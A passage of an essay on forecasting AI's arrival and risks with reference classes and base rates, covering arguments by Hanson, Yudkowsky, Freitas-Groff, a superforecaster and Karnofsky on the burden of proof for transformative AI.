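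Yudkowsky made his best argument by asking Hanson which concepts, tested before humans existed, would have helped anyone foresee human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. Hanson's rule is sensible for most forecasts, but it helps little when the new thing differs from everything used in the tests.

Even within a single class, forecasts depend on judgement. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later forecast of Hanson's in which the economy, after a transition in the next few centuries, might double "every few months or faster". His 2000 paper had suggested a doubling time of two weeks.

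Freitas-Groff accepts that forecasters can choose from many reference classes, but thinks comparing them can still be informative. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the comparison shows which ones a forecaster has to rely on to reach a given estimate. Of the classes he considers, only humans' record with the megafauna gives a chance of extinction well above 10%. Anyone who puts the risk at 50% therefore has to explain why AI is like humans, or give evidence from outside these classes.

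*Multitudinous outside views* (2020), by a superforecaster, argues that people can't choose a reference class without some model of how the world works. To predict how long Kim Jong Un will live, we could use North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68, or his family, in which his brother died at 46 and his grandfather at 82. We could also use dictators of small nuclear powers who saw what happened to Muammar Gaddafi, a class that contains only Kim. The author recommends using several models. One commenter replied that the hard part is deciding how much weight to give each model, and Freitas-Groff's average has the same difficulty.

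The author's record suggests that a good model can matter more than a good reference class. In a forecasting tournament, other superforecasters predicted share prices from past movements. The author used the prices of options, which reflect what traders expect, and scored much better. No equally well-informed market exists for the effects of AGI.

Base rates can also go out of date. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) argues that records of how long projects take no longer apply, because they come from people who worked without AI. A mathematician replied that AI sped up their work by a factor of at most 1.25. By the end of 2026, the old rate for solving famous conjectures was clearly obsolete, though this doesn't show that base rates for start-ups or biology have changed as much.

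### The burden of proof

A sceptic may accept that no class is ideal and still say that a claim as extraordinary as transformative AI this century needs extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky had shared this first reaction and thought it reasonable. He argued that the demand for extraordinary evidence usually comes from a class that makes the claim look unlikely. For example, someone who says their start-up will be the next Google has to explain how it differs from millions of others.

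How much evidence a claim needs therefore depends on the class. Karnofsky gave a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history, because AI might replace humans as the main force in the world and then create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. If humanity has between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, a century picked at random has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. To get from 1 in 1,000 to 15%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 180 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

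A claim about the arrival of AGI alone needs far less evidence. Karnofsky gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2060, while Davidson's method gave AGI 13%. Evidence seven times as likely on one view as on the other would close that gap. Karnofsky acknowledged that Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to run, had produced Davidson's report and the others he relied on. He also accepted that steady economic growth was a good reason to doubt very early dates, including 2036.

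His main objection to the sceptical classes is that they are too general. If people always reject claims that their own time or cause is exceptionally important, those who do live in the most important century will wrongly conclude that they don't.

A sceptic can reply that if there are 1,000 centuries, people who follow this rule will be right in 999 of them. The existence of an exception also doesn't show that we are living in it. This justifies starting with a low probability, but it doesn't justify refusing to revise it in light of evidence. People in the exceptional century would have evidence that people in the other 999 lacked, and a forecaster who ignored it would make the same prediction in every century.
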